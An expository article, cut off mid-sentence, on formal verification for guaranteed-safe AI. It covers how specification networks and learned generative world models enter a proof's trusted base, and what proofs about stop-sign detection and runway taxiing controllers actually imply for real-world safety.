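# Learned components in guaranteed-safe AI and the regress of trusted specifications

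## What does a safety proof depend on?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as its designers require. Chip makers rely on it routinely, and programmers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to apply the method to AI. One family of proposals, guaranteed-safe AI, would equip AI systems with proofs of safety or with proven bounds on the chance of harm.

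A safety proof is always about a description of the system and its surroundings. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ that the system should have. A tool then checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. If it doesn't, the tool typically gives a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the claim as E, M ⊨ P, where M is the system, P is the property, and ⊨ means "satisfies". Including E makes the assumptions about the environment explicit. For a device driver, E might describe the operating system around it.

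*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases a safety guarantee on a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. The verifier is the procedure that establishes, by proof or by a quantitative bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee is therefore conditional. The system is safe if the world model and the verifier are sound and the specification captures what people meant. If any of these conditions fails, the system can be dangerous even when the proof has no errors.

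"Sound" means something slightly different for each part. A sound verifier never accepts a false claim. Many verifiers can be trusted because they produce a certificate, such as a written-out proof, that is hard to find but easy to check and whose validity implies the property claimed. A sound world model includes everything that can really happen. It may also include things that cannot happen, in which case engineers call it an over-approximation. For example, a model of a lift might let passengers press any buttons in any order, including sequences no passenger would ever press. If no sequence in the model leads to an accident, no real sequence does either. In general, if R is the set of real behaviours, W is the set the model allows, and R ⊆ W, then nothing bad happens in R if nothing bad happens in W.

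Over-approximation causes false alarms. A traffic model that lets every other driver do anything will include a crash that no car could avoid, and the verifier will report it. Seshia and colleagues expect so many of these spurious reports in city driving that verification would be useless in practice. A tighter model produces fewer false alarms but is more likely to leave out behavior that really occurs.

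Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the conditional guarantee can be expressed as a probability. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, the bound is about 37%, even though the proof has no gap. Someone has to estimate ε by other means, because the proof does not supply it.

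### Verification and validation

*Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) includes the rule that a lift door is never open at a floor where the lift is not present. If op_i means "the door at floor i is open" and fl_i means "the lift is at floor i and is not moving", the rule in temporal logic is □(op_i → fl_i) for every floor i, where □ means "always".

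Suppose an engineer proves that a lift controller obeys this rule. The controller relies on a signal from an interlock, a switch on each landing that reports whether the door is shut, and the engineer's model assumes that the signal always matches the door's actual state. That assumption failed in a Houston hospital. Mechanics had installed a new generator for a lift, tested it and returned the lift to service. About 25 hours later, the lift moved with its doors open and killed an employee who was stepping in. OSHA's *Hazards of Improper Elevator Controller Wiring* (2004), a bulletin from the US workplace-safety agency, traces the death to a wire that someone had reattached to the neighbouring terminal, which bypassed the interlock.

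An electrician at a West Virginia coal plant died in a similar way in August 2025. According to *Fatal Hoisting Accident*, a report by the US mine-safety agency MSHA, stray strands of copper wire occasionally touched as the plant vibrated, and each contact bypassed the lift's door interlocks on every landing. A jumper wire left over from troubleshooting had also disabled the emergency stops. A contractor had examined the lift six days before the accident and identified no hazards, and the investigators judged that examination adequate.

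A proof about the controller's logic would have remained valid throughout both accidents. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification relative to a model. Validation means checking that the model matches the world, or that the specification matches what people meant. Improving the proof would not have revealed the loose strands, which investigators found by examining the wiring and measuring the resistance between the terminals.

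Specifications need validation too. A lift that stays at the ground floor forever satisfies the door rule, so a designer must also require that the lift eventually serves the floors people request. Some mismatches between a specification and what its users want are harder to spot. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a formal-methods firm, retell one such case in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). Researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately wrong step of algebra, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The translator turned it into a formal statement in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the formal statement was provable even though the algebra was wrong. A proof checker would be right to accept that proof. Tolmach and Klaus point out that the checker can establish only whether a theorem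 follows from its definitions and axioms. Someone else must judge whether the model represents the real program and whether the theorem expresses what its users wanted.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the proof itself does not check. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, have proved that the code does what its specification requires, and they are unusually frank about their trusted base. *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof leaves unchecked, including about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors), some 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware working as advertised, and devices not overwriting the kernel's memory. The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and that their proof checker works, but they think the other assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble.

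Verification can shrink a trusted base but cannot eliminate it. On some processors, seL4's users no longer have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool verifies its output. But some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and people have to validate those by other means.

Critics take this as a reason to expect less from proofs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library objects that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. The speaker would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The two sides agree on the logic but dispute whether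 writing the assumptions down makes them easier to check. For seL4 it plainly does, because a reviewer gets a short list of specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. That benefit depends on people being able to read and judge each item.

### Why perception resists written specifications

Some properties of a neural network are easy to write down. The best known is robustness to small changes in the input. Take a network f that classifies images, a particular image x*, a measure d of the distance between images, and a small number ε. The network is robust at x* if, for every image x,

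d(x*, x) ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x*).

This formula relates input numbers to output labels and does not refer to what the picture shows. A verifier can work with it as it stands.

A formula requiring a car to slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in its front camera would have to define the shape, position, colour and angle of every possible stop sign in terms of pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider this extremely difficult, if not impossible. They add that anyone who managed it would not need machine learning, because the definition could itself serve as the detector.

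*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) starts from the requirement that a car detect and avoid every pedestrian in any image, whatever the weather or camera angle. To state this formally, an engineer needs a description of all the images that contain pedestrians. But to a computer an image is a grid of numbers. Most such grids don't look like anything, and nobody has an exact rule for picking out the ones that show a person. A method that could find the number and positions of pedestrians in an image without error would already have solved the problem the car's network is meant to solve.

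A definition of "pedestrian" has to connect to pixels at some point, and defining the concept through its parts does not make that connection. A logical formula can express how a head, torso, arms and legs fit together, but it defines one concept that nobody can specify using four others that nobody can specify either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem.

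The difficulty comes from perception, not from neural networks as such. Girard-Satabin and colleagues describe how an earlier team built a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as a neural network and proved that it satisfied various safety properties. The team could do this because other equipment had already converted the aircraft's surroundings into numbers with defined meanings, such as the presence and position of an intruding aircraft, so engineers could write safety rules as inequalities between those numbers.

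Seshia and colleagues propose avoiding the obstacle by specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of the image classifier. A rule such as "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to formalise and does not mention any network. This makes the specification Φ easier to write but moves much of the difficulty to the environment model E, because a proof of the rule needs E to connect objects on the road with what the cameras register. They also warn that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables such a model should contain.

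Engineers therefore use a network trained on examples, the only tool that recognises stop signs and pedestrians reasonably well. The network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training data rather than a written definition.

### Where a learned component can sit

A safety proof may be about a learned component. In the case of the ACAS Xu network, people wrote the safety rules, and the verifier proved that the network satisfies them. The meaning of those rules doesn't depend on how the network works internally.

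A learned component may also help to find the proof. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to generate about 6.5 million lines of proof for the code library behind the Signal messaging protocol. These proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted material, consisting of the specifications and a formal account of how the processor executes instructions. The system accepts a proof only if the small core of the proof checker Lean has checked it against the approved specification, so an error by a proof-writing agent wastes time but does not produce a false guarantee. An agent also helped to write the specifications under human guidance, but the specifications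 themselves are fixed text in a formal language and contain no neural network.

The situation changes when the learned component fixes what the proof means. Xie and colleagues propose exactly this for the stop sign. They train a second network, g, to recognise stop signs, and then state the requirement on the driving network f as

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

The network g is called a specification network. The formula is short and a verifier can handle it, but in it "stop sign" means whatever g classifies as one. Similarly, with a learned world model, "what can happen" means whatever the trained model allows. In both cases the learned component is part of the trusted base, and a reviewer can't read and judge it as they can seL4's assumptions.

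What does a safety proof establish when its specification or world model includes a network that nobody has proved correct? Proving that network correct would require another specification, which might also need a learned component. Does this lead to an endless regress, or can people reasonably stop at some point?

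## What does a proof mean when a neural network defines the property or stands in for the world?

Xie and colleagues write rules like the stop-sign rule in a small formal language, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL). A NESAL property lists the networks to run, with a condition on their inputs in front and a condition on their outputs behind. For the stop sign it reads

{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}.

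The condition x₁ = x₂ means that both networks receive the same image. The property covers every possible grid of pixel values, not just photographs, and most of these grids look like static.

### Two networks in one constraint problem

A solver proves such a property by searching for an exception to it. To do that, it needs both networks in the form of equations. In the networks these solvers usually handle, each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up, and replaces a negative total with zero. If Y is the total and X is the neuron's output, then

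Y = w₁X₁ + … + wₖXₖ,  Y ≤ 0 → X = 0,  Y > 0 → X = Y.

Writing this down for every neuron in f gives a formula φ_f whose only solutions are the values that f really computes. The same procedure gives φ_g for the detector. The solver then looks for values that satisfy both formulas and also break the rule:

φ_f ∧ φ_g ∧ (x₁ = x₂) ∧ (y₂ = yes) ∧ (y₁ ≠ decelerate).

Any solution includes the pixels of an image on which g outputs "yes" and f doesn't brake, so it is a counterexample. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the rule holds for every image. Theorem 1 of the paper reverses this, stating that f satisfies the property if and only if the negated condition is satisfiable. This is clearly a misprint, because the paper's background section describes the test correctly.

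The solver processes both f and g as lists of equations, so Xie and colleagues could build their tool on an existing solver, Marabou, without substantial changes to its core. For the same reason, the solver cannot detect when g recognises stop signs badly.

They tried the tool on 2,200 tasks, using an ordinary laptop processor and a limit of 30 minutes per task. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and from a German collection of traffic-sign photographs, of which they used ten sign types. The networks were tiny. For the property closest to the stop-sign rule, they shrank the traffic signs to 16 × 16 pixels and used a classifier with three hidden layers of 12 neurons and a detector with three hidden layers of five. They tested three properties:

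| Property | Specification network | Result on digits | Result on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If g detects class c, f outputs c | A detector for one class | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved every time |
| On images that resemble the training data, f is confident in its answer | An autoencoder, which flags unfamiliar images | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| f and g give the same outputs to within a set error | A second classifier | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

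Only 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof. These covered ten sign types, with five separately trained pairs of networks for each. Xie and colleagues think there were many counterexamples because they had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties. They suspect the proofs succeeded because the traffic-sign images have low resolution.

The counterexamples are arguably more useful than the proofs. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it tends to do this poorly on images unlike those it was trained on. When Xie and colleagues removed the autoencoder from the second property, the solver's counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to a digit from the collection. With the autoencoder in place, the counterexamples they show look like real handwriting. A developer can use such an image even if the specification network is unreliable, because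 they can look at it and decide whether it shows a seven. No one can look through the infinitely many images that a proof covers, so anyone relying on the proof has to trust the specification network.

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) lists this method among the solver-based techniques that cannot handle large inputs and networks, and replaces exact search with approximate bounds on each layer's possible outputs. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), engineers also can't use VNN-LIB, a common format for verification queries, to state a property that relates f to g, because the format describes one network at a time.

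### What the proof implies about real stop signs

Suppose the solver has proved the stop-sign rule. Take any image that really contains a stop sign, and suppose f fails to brake. Then g cannot have output "yes", because the proof rules out that combination. Every failure of f at a real sign is therefore an image on which g missed the sign. If S is the set of images that really contain a stop sign,

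{x ∈ S : f(x) ≠ decelerate} ⊆ {x ∈ S : g(x) = no}.

A set cannot be more probable than a set that contains it, so the rate at which f fails at real signs is at most the rate at which g misses them.

Suppose testers run g on 10,000 photographs of stop signs and it misses 200. They then know, without running f, that f fails to brake on at most 200 of the photographs, or 2%. For signs outside the sample, the 2% is only an estimate. It needs a margin for chance and holds only if the photographs are typical of what the car will meet.

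The testers could have run f on the same photographs and counted the failures exactly. For those 10,000 photographs, the proof adds nothing to a direct test, and its bound may be much too pessimistic, since the true count might be 200 or only three.

The proof is more useful beyond the test set, because the inequality holds under any conditions. In fog, for example, f's failure rate is at most g's miss rate. The inequality also holds for images designed by an attacker, so a sticker that stops f from braking at a sign must also stop g from detecting the sign. One careful study of g can serve for many driving networks and their software updates, provided that each version passes the proof. These benefits matter only if g is easier to assess than f, which is plausible because g has a single task and people can label its test images quickly.

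### Empty proofs, false alarms and shared errors

A detector that outputs "no" on every image makes the stop-sign rule true for any f, including one that never brakes. The rule is then vacuously true, which is also why the mistranslated algebra problem, with its impossible assumption, was provable. The inequality still holds, but the miss rate is 100%, so it allows f to fail at every sign. A proof that comes without g's miss rate therefore gives no information about stop signs.

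Low resolution may explain the 50 traffic-sign proofs, as Xie and colleagues believe, but a detector that seldom or never outputs "yes" would produce the same result. They do not report how often their specification networks detected the signs they were trained to detect. An engineer can use the solver to check whether any image makes g output "yes", but the image it finds may look like static. Running g on real photographs is a better check.

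False alarms cause the opposite problem. If g outputs "yes" on a red advertisement, an f that correctly drives past it will fail verification. The developer can retrain f until it passes, but then the car will brake for advertisements. If g raises a false alarm on one frame in 1,000 and the camera takes 20 frames a second, an f that satisfies the rule will brake for no reason about every 50 seconds.

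Most detectors compute a score and output "yes" above a threshold, so engineers can trade one kind of error for the other. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and strengthens the guarantee, but it also increases false alarms and makes the rule harder to prove. If the threshold is so low that g always outputs "yes", the miss rate is zero and only a car that brakes constantly can satisfy the rule.

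Static makes false alarms worse, because a single meaningless grid on which g outputs "yes" and f doesn't brake is enough to make the proof fail. Engineers could add an autoencoder, as in the second property, and apply the braking requirement only when g outputs "yes" and the autoencoder treats the image as familiar. But the guarantee then omits every real sign that the autoencoder treats as unfamiliar. If g misses 200 of the 10,000 signs and the autoencoder rejects another 300, f may fail on up to 500 of them, and the bound rises from 2% to 5%. The trusted base also contains two learned components instead of one.

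Finally, f and g may make the same mistakes. Suppose neither network has ever been shown a sign half covered in snow, and both miss such signs. The proof still holds, because the rule doesn't constrain f when g outputs "no". Of the 200 signs that g misses, f might fail to brake at only ten if it learned from different pictures, but at 180 if it learned from the same ones. The proof is equally valid in both cases. The problem is worse if the testers draw their 10,000 photographs from the same collection as the training pictures, because they will have no snowy signs either and the measured miss rate will be too low.

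Xie and colleagues recognize this danger and call it crucial to train the specification network on different data from the network under test. They also recommend using a different architecture and training settings. They suggest that researchers and companies share specification networks publicly, and that regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV supply reference networks. A regulator's network would stop a manufacturer from choosing a g that its own f can easily satisfy. But any errors in that network would affect every manufacturer's proofs, and a company that trained f to imitate the published g would copy g's mistakes. Separate data makes shared errors less likely, but f and g may still make the same mistakes in conditions that are rare in everyone's data.

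Later work covers a wider range of concepts but still depends on a learned component. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, take their concepts from CLIP, a large network trained on pictures and captions. They build a map between the internal representations of CLIP and those of the classifier under test, which lets them check properties stated in natural language. Engineers no longer have to train a detector for each concept. But CLIP and the map then determine what each concept means, and it is much harder to keep CLIP's training data separate from the classifier's than it is to do so for a small purpose-built detector.

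Daniel Neider, one of the inventors of specification networks, also co-wrote *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that gives learned models a more limited role. The agenda still lists specification networks as one way to state properties that link a neural network to the symbolic software that uses its output. But it proposes using large pretrained models as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles", with independent checks on their output wherever correct output can be formally specified. It pays particular attention to the step at which a perception network turns pixels into symbols such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". A mistake at that step can produce a well-formed symbol and still invalidate all the reasoning that follows. The agenda therefore recommends that perception components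 pass on their uncertainty and report "unknown" when their assumptions fail. The stop-sign rule does not allow "unknown", since g must output "yes" or "no".

### A generator in place of the camera

The world model can also include a learned component. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) comes close to this by putting image-generating networks in the specification to represent real-world changes in the input. It acknowledges the "obvious limitation" that the guarantee is only as good as those networks. In other work, a generator replaces the camera, so a trained network determines which images the system can receive.

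*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies an aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. A camera on the right wing takes pictures, which software reduces to 8 × 16 grey pixels. A neural network uses each reduced picture to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, the angle between its direction and the runway's. A formula then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

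The aircraft's motion is easy to describe, since two short equations give the next p and θ from the current values and the steering angle. The pictures are harder to describe because no one can define which 128-pixel images look like a runway.

Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce the images. In a GAN, one network generates images and a second learns to distinguish them from the training images, so that each improves against the other. The training set held 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The generator G takes the aircraft's state s = (p, θ) and two extra numbers z, and outputs an image. The extra numbers account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

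The output of G has the same format as the input of the controller C, so the two networks can be joined into one:

h(s, z) = C(G(s, z)).

The joined network has four inputs instead of 128, and existing tools can analyse it. Most of those tools accept only certain kinds of layer, so Katz and colleagues first had to replace their best generator with a simpler network trained to imitate it.

They divided the possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool found the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller could command from any state in the cell and for any allowed z. They then used the equations of motion to over-approximate the set of cells that the aircraft might occupy at the next step.

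They used this map of possible moves to examine two properties. The first is that the aircraft never leaves the runway. They proved this for a large region of starting states, and the analysis was inconclusive mainly where the aircraft starts near the edge and points outward, when it probably has no time to turn. The second is that the controller guides the aircraft towards the centre. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of states it can reach shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region around the centreline and stays there.

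Both results cover every image that G can produce and no others. The range of z is therefore part of the world model, and Katz and colleagues changed it. They had trained the generator with each extra number between −1 and 1. After the first verification results, they noticed that values near the ends of that range often produced images with odd artefacts, so they cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. This was reasonable, and by their own measure it reduced coverage only slightly. But removing images from the world model makes a proof easier, so a proof of this kind depends heavily on someone's judgement that the removed images don't matter.

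Their measure of coverage is a form of recall. For each training image oᵢ, taken at state sᵢ, they used the verification tool to find the closest image that the generator can produce at that state:

dᵢ = min over z of ‖oᵢ − G(sᵢ, z)‖.

Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Recall at distance r is the share of training images with dᵢ ≤ r. Katz and colleagues plot it for all values of r but do not name a value that would count as good enough. The distances were clearly larger for a bad generator, which they had trained differently and which produced only images from between the centreline dashes.

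Even when recall is high, the proof covers only generated images. It doesn't cover a real image at distance 0.5 from the nearest generated one, and neural networks sometimes react sharply to small changes in their input. Katz and colleagues also computed recall on their training images, all of which came from a simulator. They left other weather and times of day to future work.

Besides the generator, this world model had another questionable part, the assumption that the controller updates the steering once a second. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, repeated the analysis at other rates with a modified method. They could verify 90% of the cells at one update per second, 76% at ten and none at 100. The drop came from approximation errors accumulating over more steps, not from the aircraft becoming less safe, since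 faster steering normally improves control. With a different method they verified 84% of the cells for steering that adjusts continuously, although for about 80% of the cells standard tools could neither confirm nor refute one of the approximations that method relies on. They could find and challenge the once-a-second assumption because it was written down as a number, but any wrong assumptions the generator makes about runways are harder to find because they are spread across its weights.

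### The assumption that connects generated images to real ones

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state what such a proof needs in order to apply to the real camera. Let h(s, ω) now stand for the image that the camera delivers at state s in surroundings ω, which include the lighting, the road surface and everything else in view. They assume that for every s and every ω there is some z with

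‖h(s, ω) − G(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

Every real image must lie within ε of a generated one. The verifier then checks the controller on every image within ε of a generated one.

Under this assumption, safety in the model implies safety in reality. The argument is by induction on time steps. The real system and the model start in the same state. Suppose that at some step the model's set of reachable states includes the real state. The real image lies within ε of a generated image, so the verifier's analysis already covers the action the controller takes on it. The next real state is therefore in the model's next set as well. It follows that the model includes everything the real system can do, which is the condition R ⊆ W that a sound world model has to meet.

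As is usual with over-approximations, a larger ε makes the assumption easier to believe but the proof harder, because the controller must behave safely on more heavily distorted images.

Ma and colleagues correctly regard their assumption as much weaker than requiring the generator to match the camera exactly. They write that, in practice, it requires enough training data and a sufficiently rich generator. They do not report a measured ε for any of their three test settings. In the two simulated settings, the generator learned from 20,000 images. In the third, a model racing car drove through a physical miniature city, and they adapted the generator using 400 hand-labelled photographs. Their method includes a statistical guarantee based on 2,000 sampled starting states, but it concerns where the vehicle starts and doesn't test whether the generator covers the camera's images.

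No finite number of photographs can prove the assumption, because it covers every state and all surroundings. Suppose engineers check a million photographs and find each one within ε of a generated image. The assumption could still be false, because low sun on a wet runway might produce an image far from anything the generator can make. A single photograph showing this would refute the assumption, but none of the million happens to show it.

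Engineers could close the gap with a further assumption about how quickly images change. Suppose that a change of size r in the state or surroundings alters the real image by at most L·r, and that the same change in the state alters the generated image by at most K·r. Suppose also that every possible situation lies within r of one that they photographed, and that every photograph lies within m of a generated image. Then the coverage assumption holds with

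ε = m + (L + K)·r.

But real images can change abruptly, for instance when a person steps out from behind a van, so L may be enormous. The photographs must also cover every combination of conditions. Ten conditions with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, and nobody has a complete list of the conditions that matter. Statistics can support the weaker claim that exceptions are rare under the conditions in which the photographs were taken.

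### World models with fewer or clearer unknowns

In a GAN the extra numbers z have no physical meaning, and researchers have recently dealt with this in two ways. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove z by using a deterministic world model that produces exactly one image for each physical state. They argue that since no one knows what z stands for, verifiers have to allow a wide range for it and so consider images that the camera would never produce. On four simulated control tasks, their model's images had 3 to 17 times less squared error than a GAN's, and the verifier's bounds on the margin of safety were 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

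Geng and colleagues get part of that precision by treating the camera as a fixed function from states to images, with no change in lighting, dirt or background. If the real camera can produce two very different images at the same position, a model with one image per position cannot be close to both. They acknowledge that large lighting variations may cause trouble, and they state that their certificates hold only for the system with the world model in it, not for the real one.

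Geng and colleagues' training method departs from the independence that Xie and colleagues recommend for specification networks. One term penalises the world model whenever the controller under test reacts differently to the generated image than to the real one. This makes sense because the proof needs the model to reproduce the controller's actions on real images, and the generated images don't have to be perfect for that. If the controller misreads a real image, it should misread the generated one in the same way. On a task where a car has to climb a hill, the term cut the average error in the controller's actions from 0.248 to 0.018. But when Geng and colleagues gave it a very large weight, the images deteriorated and the model fitted the controller rather than the camera, so they settled on a small weight.

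Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the extra numbers but make each one stand for a physical quantity, such as the lighting, that ranges over a stated interval. A proof then covers a definite set of conditions, which a reviewer can compare with those in which the vehicle will operate. The intervals don't show whether the network renders those conditions correctly or whether something important has been left out. Akinwande and colleagues fit the model to images alone and never tune it to the controller.

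They compared their model's images with simulator images held out from training, using a standard structural similarity score on which 1 means identical. On the taxiing task, their model scored 0.904, while the simplified generator that Katz and colleagues had verified, which is about the same size as their model, scored 0.849. The gap was wider on an emergency-braking task, in which a car must stop before an obstacle. With colour images, their model scored 0.823 and an earlier GAN scored 0.489, although the GAN had about 130 times as many parameters.

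Akinwande and colleagues' verification results show that a proof can be complete even when the world model is not faithful. Their braking task divides starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. On a greyscale version, with an older GAN in place of the camera, they settled every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. Yet the GAN had a similarity score of only 0.449, and they observe that such GANs get the average brightness of the scene right but lose its structure. The results therefore apply to a car whose camera produces images only loosely like those of the simulated road. With their own, more faithful colour model, they had settled over 80% of the cells after 550 hours of computing on a graphics processor.

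The need for a proof can also give developers a reason to choose a less accurate perception network. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original network with a simpler type that is easier to analyse. With ten hours of computing for each network, they verified 120 cells using the simpler network and ten using one of the original type and size. But the original type had an average distance error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the simpler one.

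Akinwande and colleagues write that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces", and they measure the match by experiment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) makes this kind of measurement part of the method. It verifies a probabilistic model of a vision-based system, then validates the model in the environment where the system will run. The validation measures how well the model fits that environment, and the method does not claim that the model covers every possible image.

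## Where do guaranteed-safe AI proposals let learned components in?

The proofs for the stop-sign detector and the runway generator each include one trained network. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the full range of world models, specifications and verifiers, and rank the kinds of each by how much safety they would provide if they worked. They define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one whose world model, specification and verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee. A developer may use one world model, a set of them, or a probability distribution over several, and the same goes for specifications.

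That choice can decide whether an action counts as safe. Suppose grid operators have two models of the same power grid. In one, a planned switching operation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a blackout. In the other, the chance is 1 in 2. If the operators treat the models as a set, the guarantee has to hold in both, so the best bound they can state is 50%. If they give the alarming model a weight of 1% and the other 99%, the average risk is

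0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5%.

Operators who accept risks of up to 1% would refuse the operation in the first case and approve it in the second. Suppose a neural network supplies the weights and wrongly gives the alarming model only 0.01%. The computed risk falls to about 0.015%, even though every step of the calculation is correct. So the weights belong to the trusted base, even if people wrote both grid models by hand.

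### From black-box simulators to physical laws

Dalrymple and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 5 for world models. Several levels refer to causal models, which represent what influences what and how strongly. The right-hand column below adds what remains in the trusted base at each level.

| Level | World model | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None stated; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and design | Whatever the system absorbed in training |
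| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator's weights |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature | The generator, wherever the tests don't reach |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts audit in full | The experts' judgement |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The laws, and the assumptions of that proof |
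| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | The specification |

A level 3 model may be produced by machine learning and still not be a learned component. Once it is written as equations or a program, experts can read what determines its behaviour, and how it was produced no longer matters much. A level 1 simulator has no such readable form, because its behaviour is spread over millions of weights.

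The stop-sign rule comes close to level 5. It covers every possible grid of pixels, so the proof needs no assumption about which images a camera will deliver. But it only requires the network to output "decelerate". A rule that the car must stop in time would also need a model of the brakes and the road.

Level 1 generalizes the generator idea. Katz and colleagues used a network to produce the camera images but described the aircraft's motion with two short equations. A full level 1 simulator also learns the motion, and perhaps the behaviour of other people and machines. Carrying a proof over to reality therefore requires a stronger assumption. Every real image must still lie near a generated one, and the simulator must also allow every real sequence of events.

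Robotics engineers already use simulators of this kind, though not for proofs. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a September 2026 survey, describes systems that train a robot's control software inside a learned model. One, LUMOS, learns skills there and transfers them to a real robot without further tuning. WorldGym uses a learned simulator for testing. Starting from a real camera frame, a video model generates what happens as the robot acts, and a vision-language model scores the results. The video model stands in for the world, and the vision-language model for the specification. This produces an estimate from sampled runs, with no bound on how far the video model departs from reality.

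The survey concludes that a single learned model "can host both the policy update and the audit of the result". This saves work but risks the same problem as pairing a detector with a driving network that makes the same mistakes. If the model wrongly simulates a gripper holding a wet glass, the robot learns a grip that depends on the error, and the audit approves that grip.

A simulator can also use data without becoming a black box. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple paper co-author Nora Ammann, gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which engineers trained entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The hardest part to model was the contact between the soft rubber and the ball. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann notes that this abstraction has no certified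 error bound. Still, a reviewer can see the three springs and ask whether worn or damp rubber behaves like them, but can't make a comparable check by looking at the weights of a video model.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a way to get from level 1 to something a verifier can analyze. An agent would learn a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic abstraction of it. The paper cites earlier research in which learned world models come with a measurable abstraction error, which is how far the simplified model departs from what it represents. This error could play the role of ε in the assumption about generated images. But because it comes from data, it is most informative about situations like those in which the agent gathered the data.

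The upper levels are still largely research goals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as one route to safety by design. It says these models range from probabilistic causal models to sound abstractions of physical laws, and that they are challenging to construct.

### Written logic over learned concepts

The scale for specifications runs from 0, where there is none, to 7, where the specification captures everything that people might want in every context. Level 4 matters most here. At this level, people write the logical structure of the specification, but neural networks decide whether its basic concepts apply. A rule for a delivery robot might read

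□ (person_ahead ∧ closer_than_2m → speed < 0.5),

where □ again means "always". The connectives and the two numbers are ordinary text. Whether a person is ahead is up to a trained network. The stop-sign rule has the same form, with a single learned concept, so a specification network is a level 4 specification in miniature.

This is an improvement on a single network that classifies outcomes as acceptable or not, because a reviewer can read the rule and notice that it omits dogs, or that two metres is too close on a wet floor. Testers can also check each concept separately, using photographs that people have labelled.

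The difficulty is that errors add up. If a rule uses k learned concepts, and the i-th gives a wrong answer on a share eᵢ of inputs, then at least one is wrong on a share of up to

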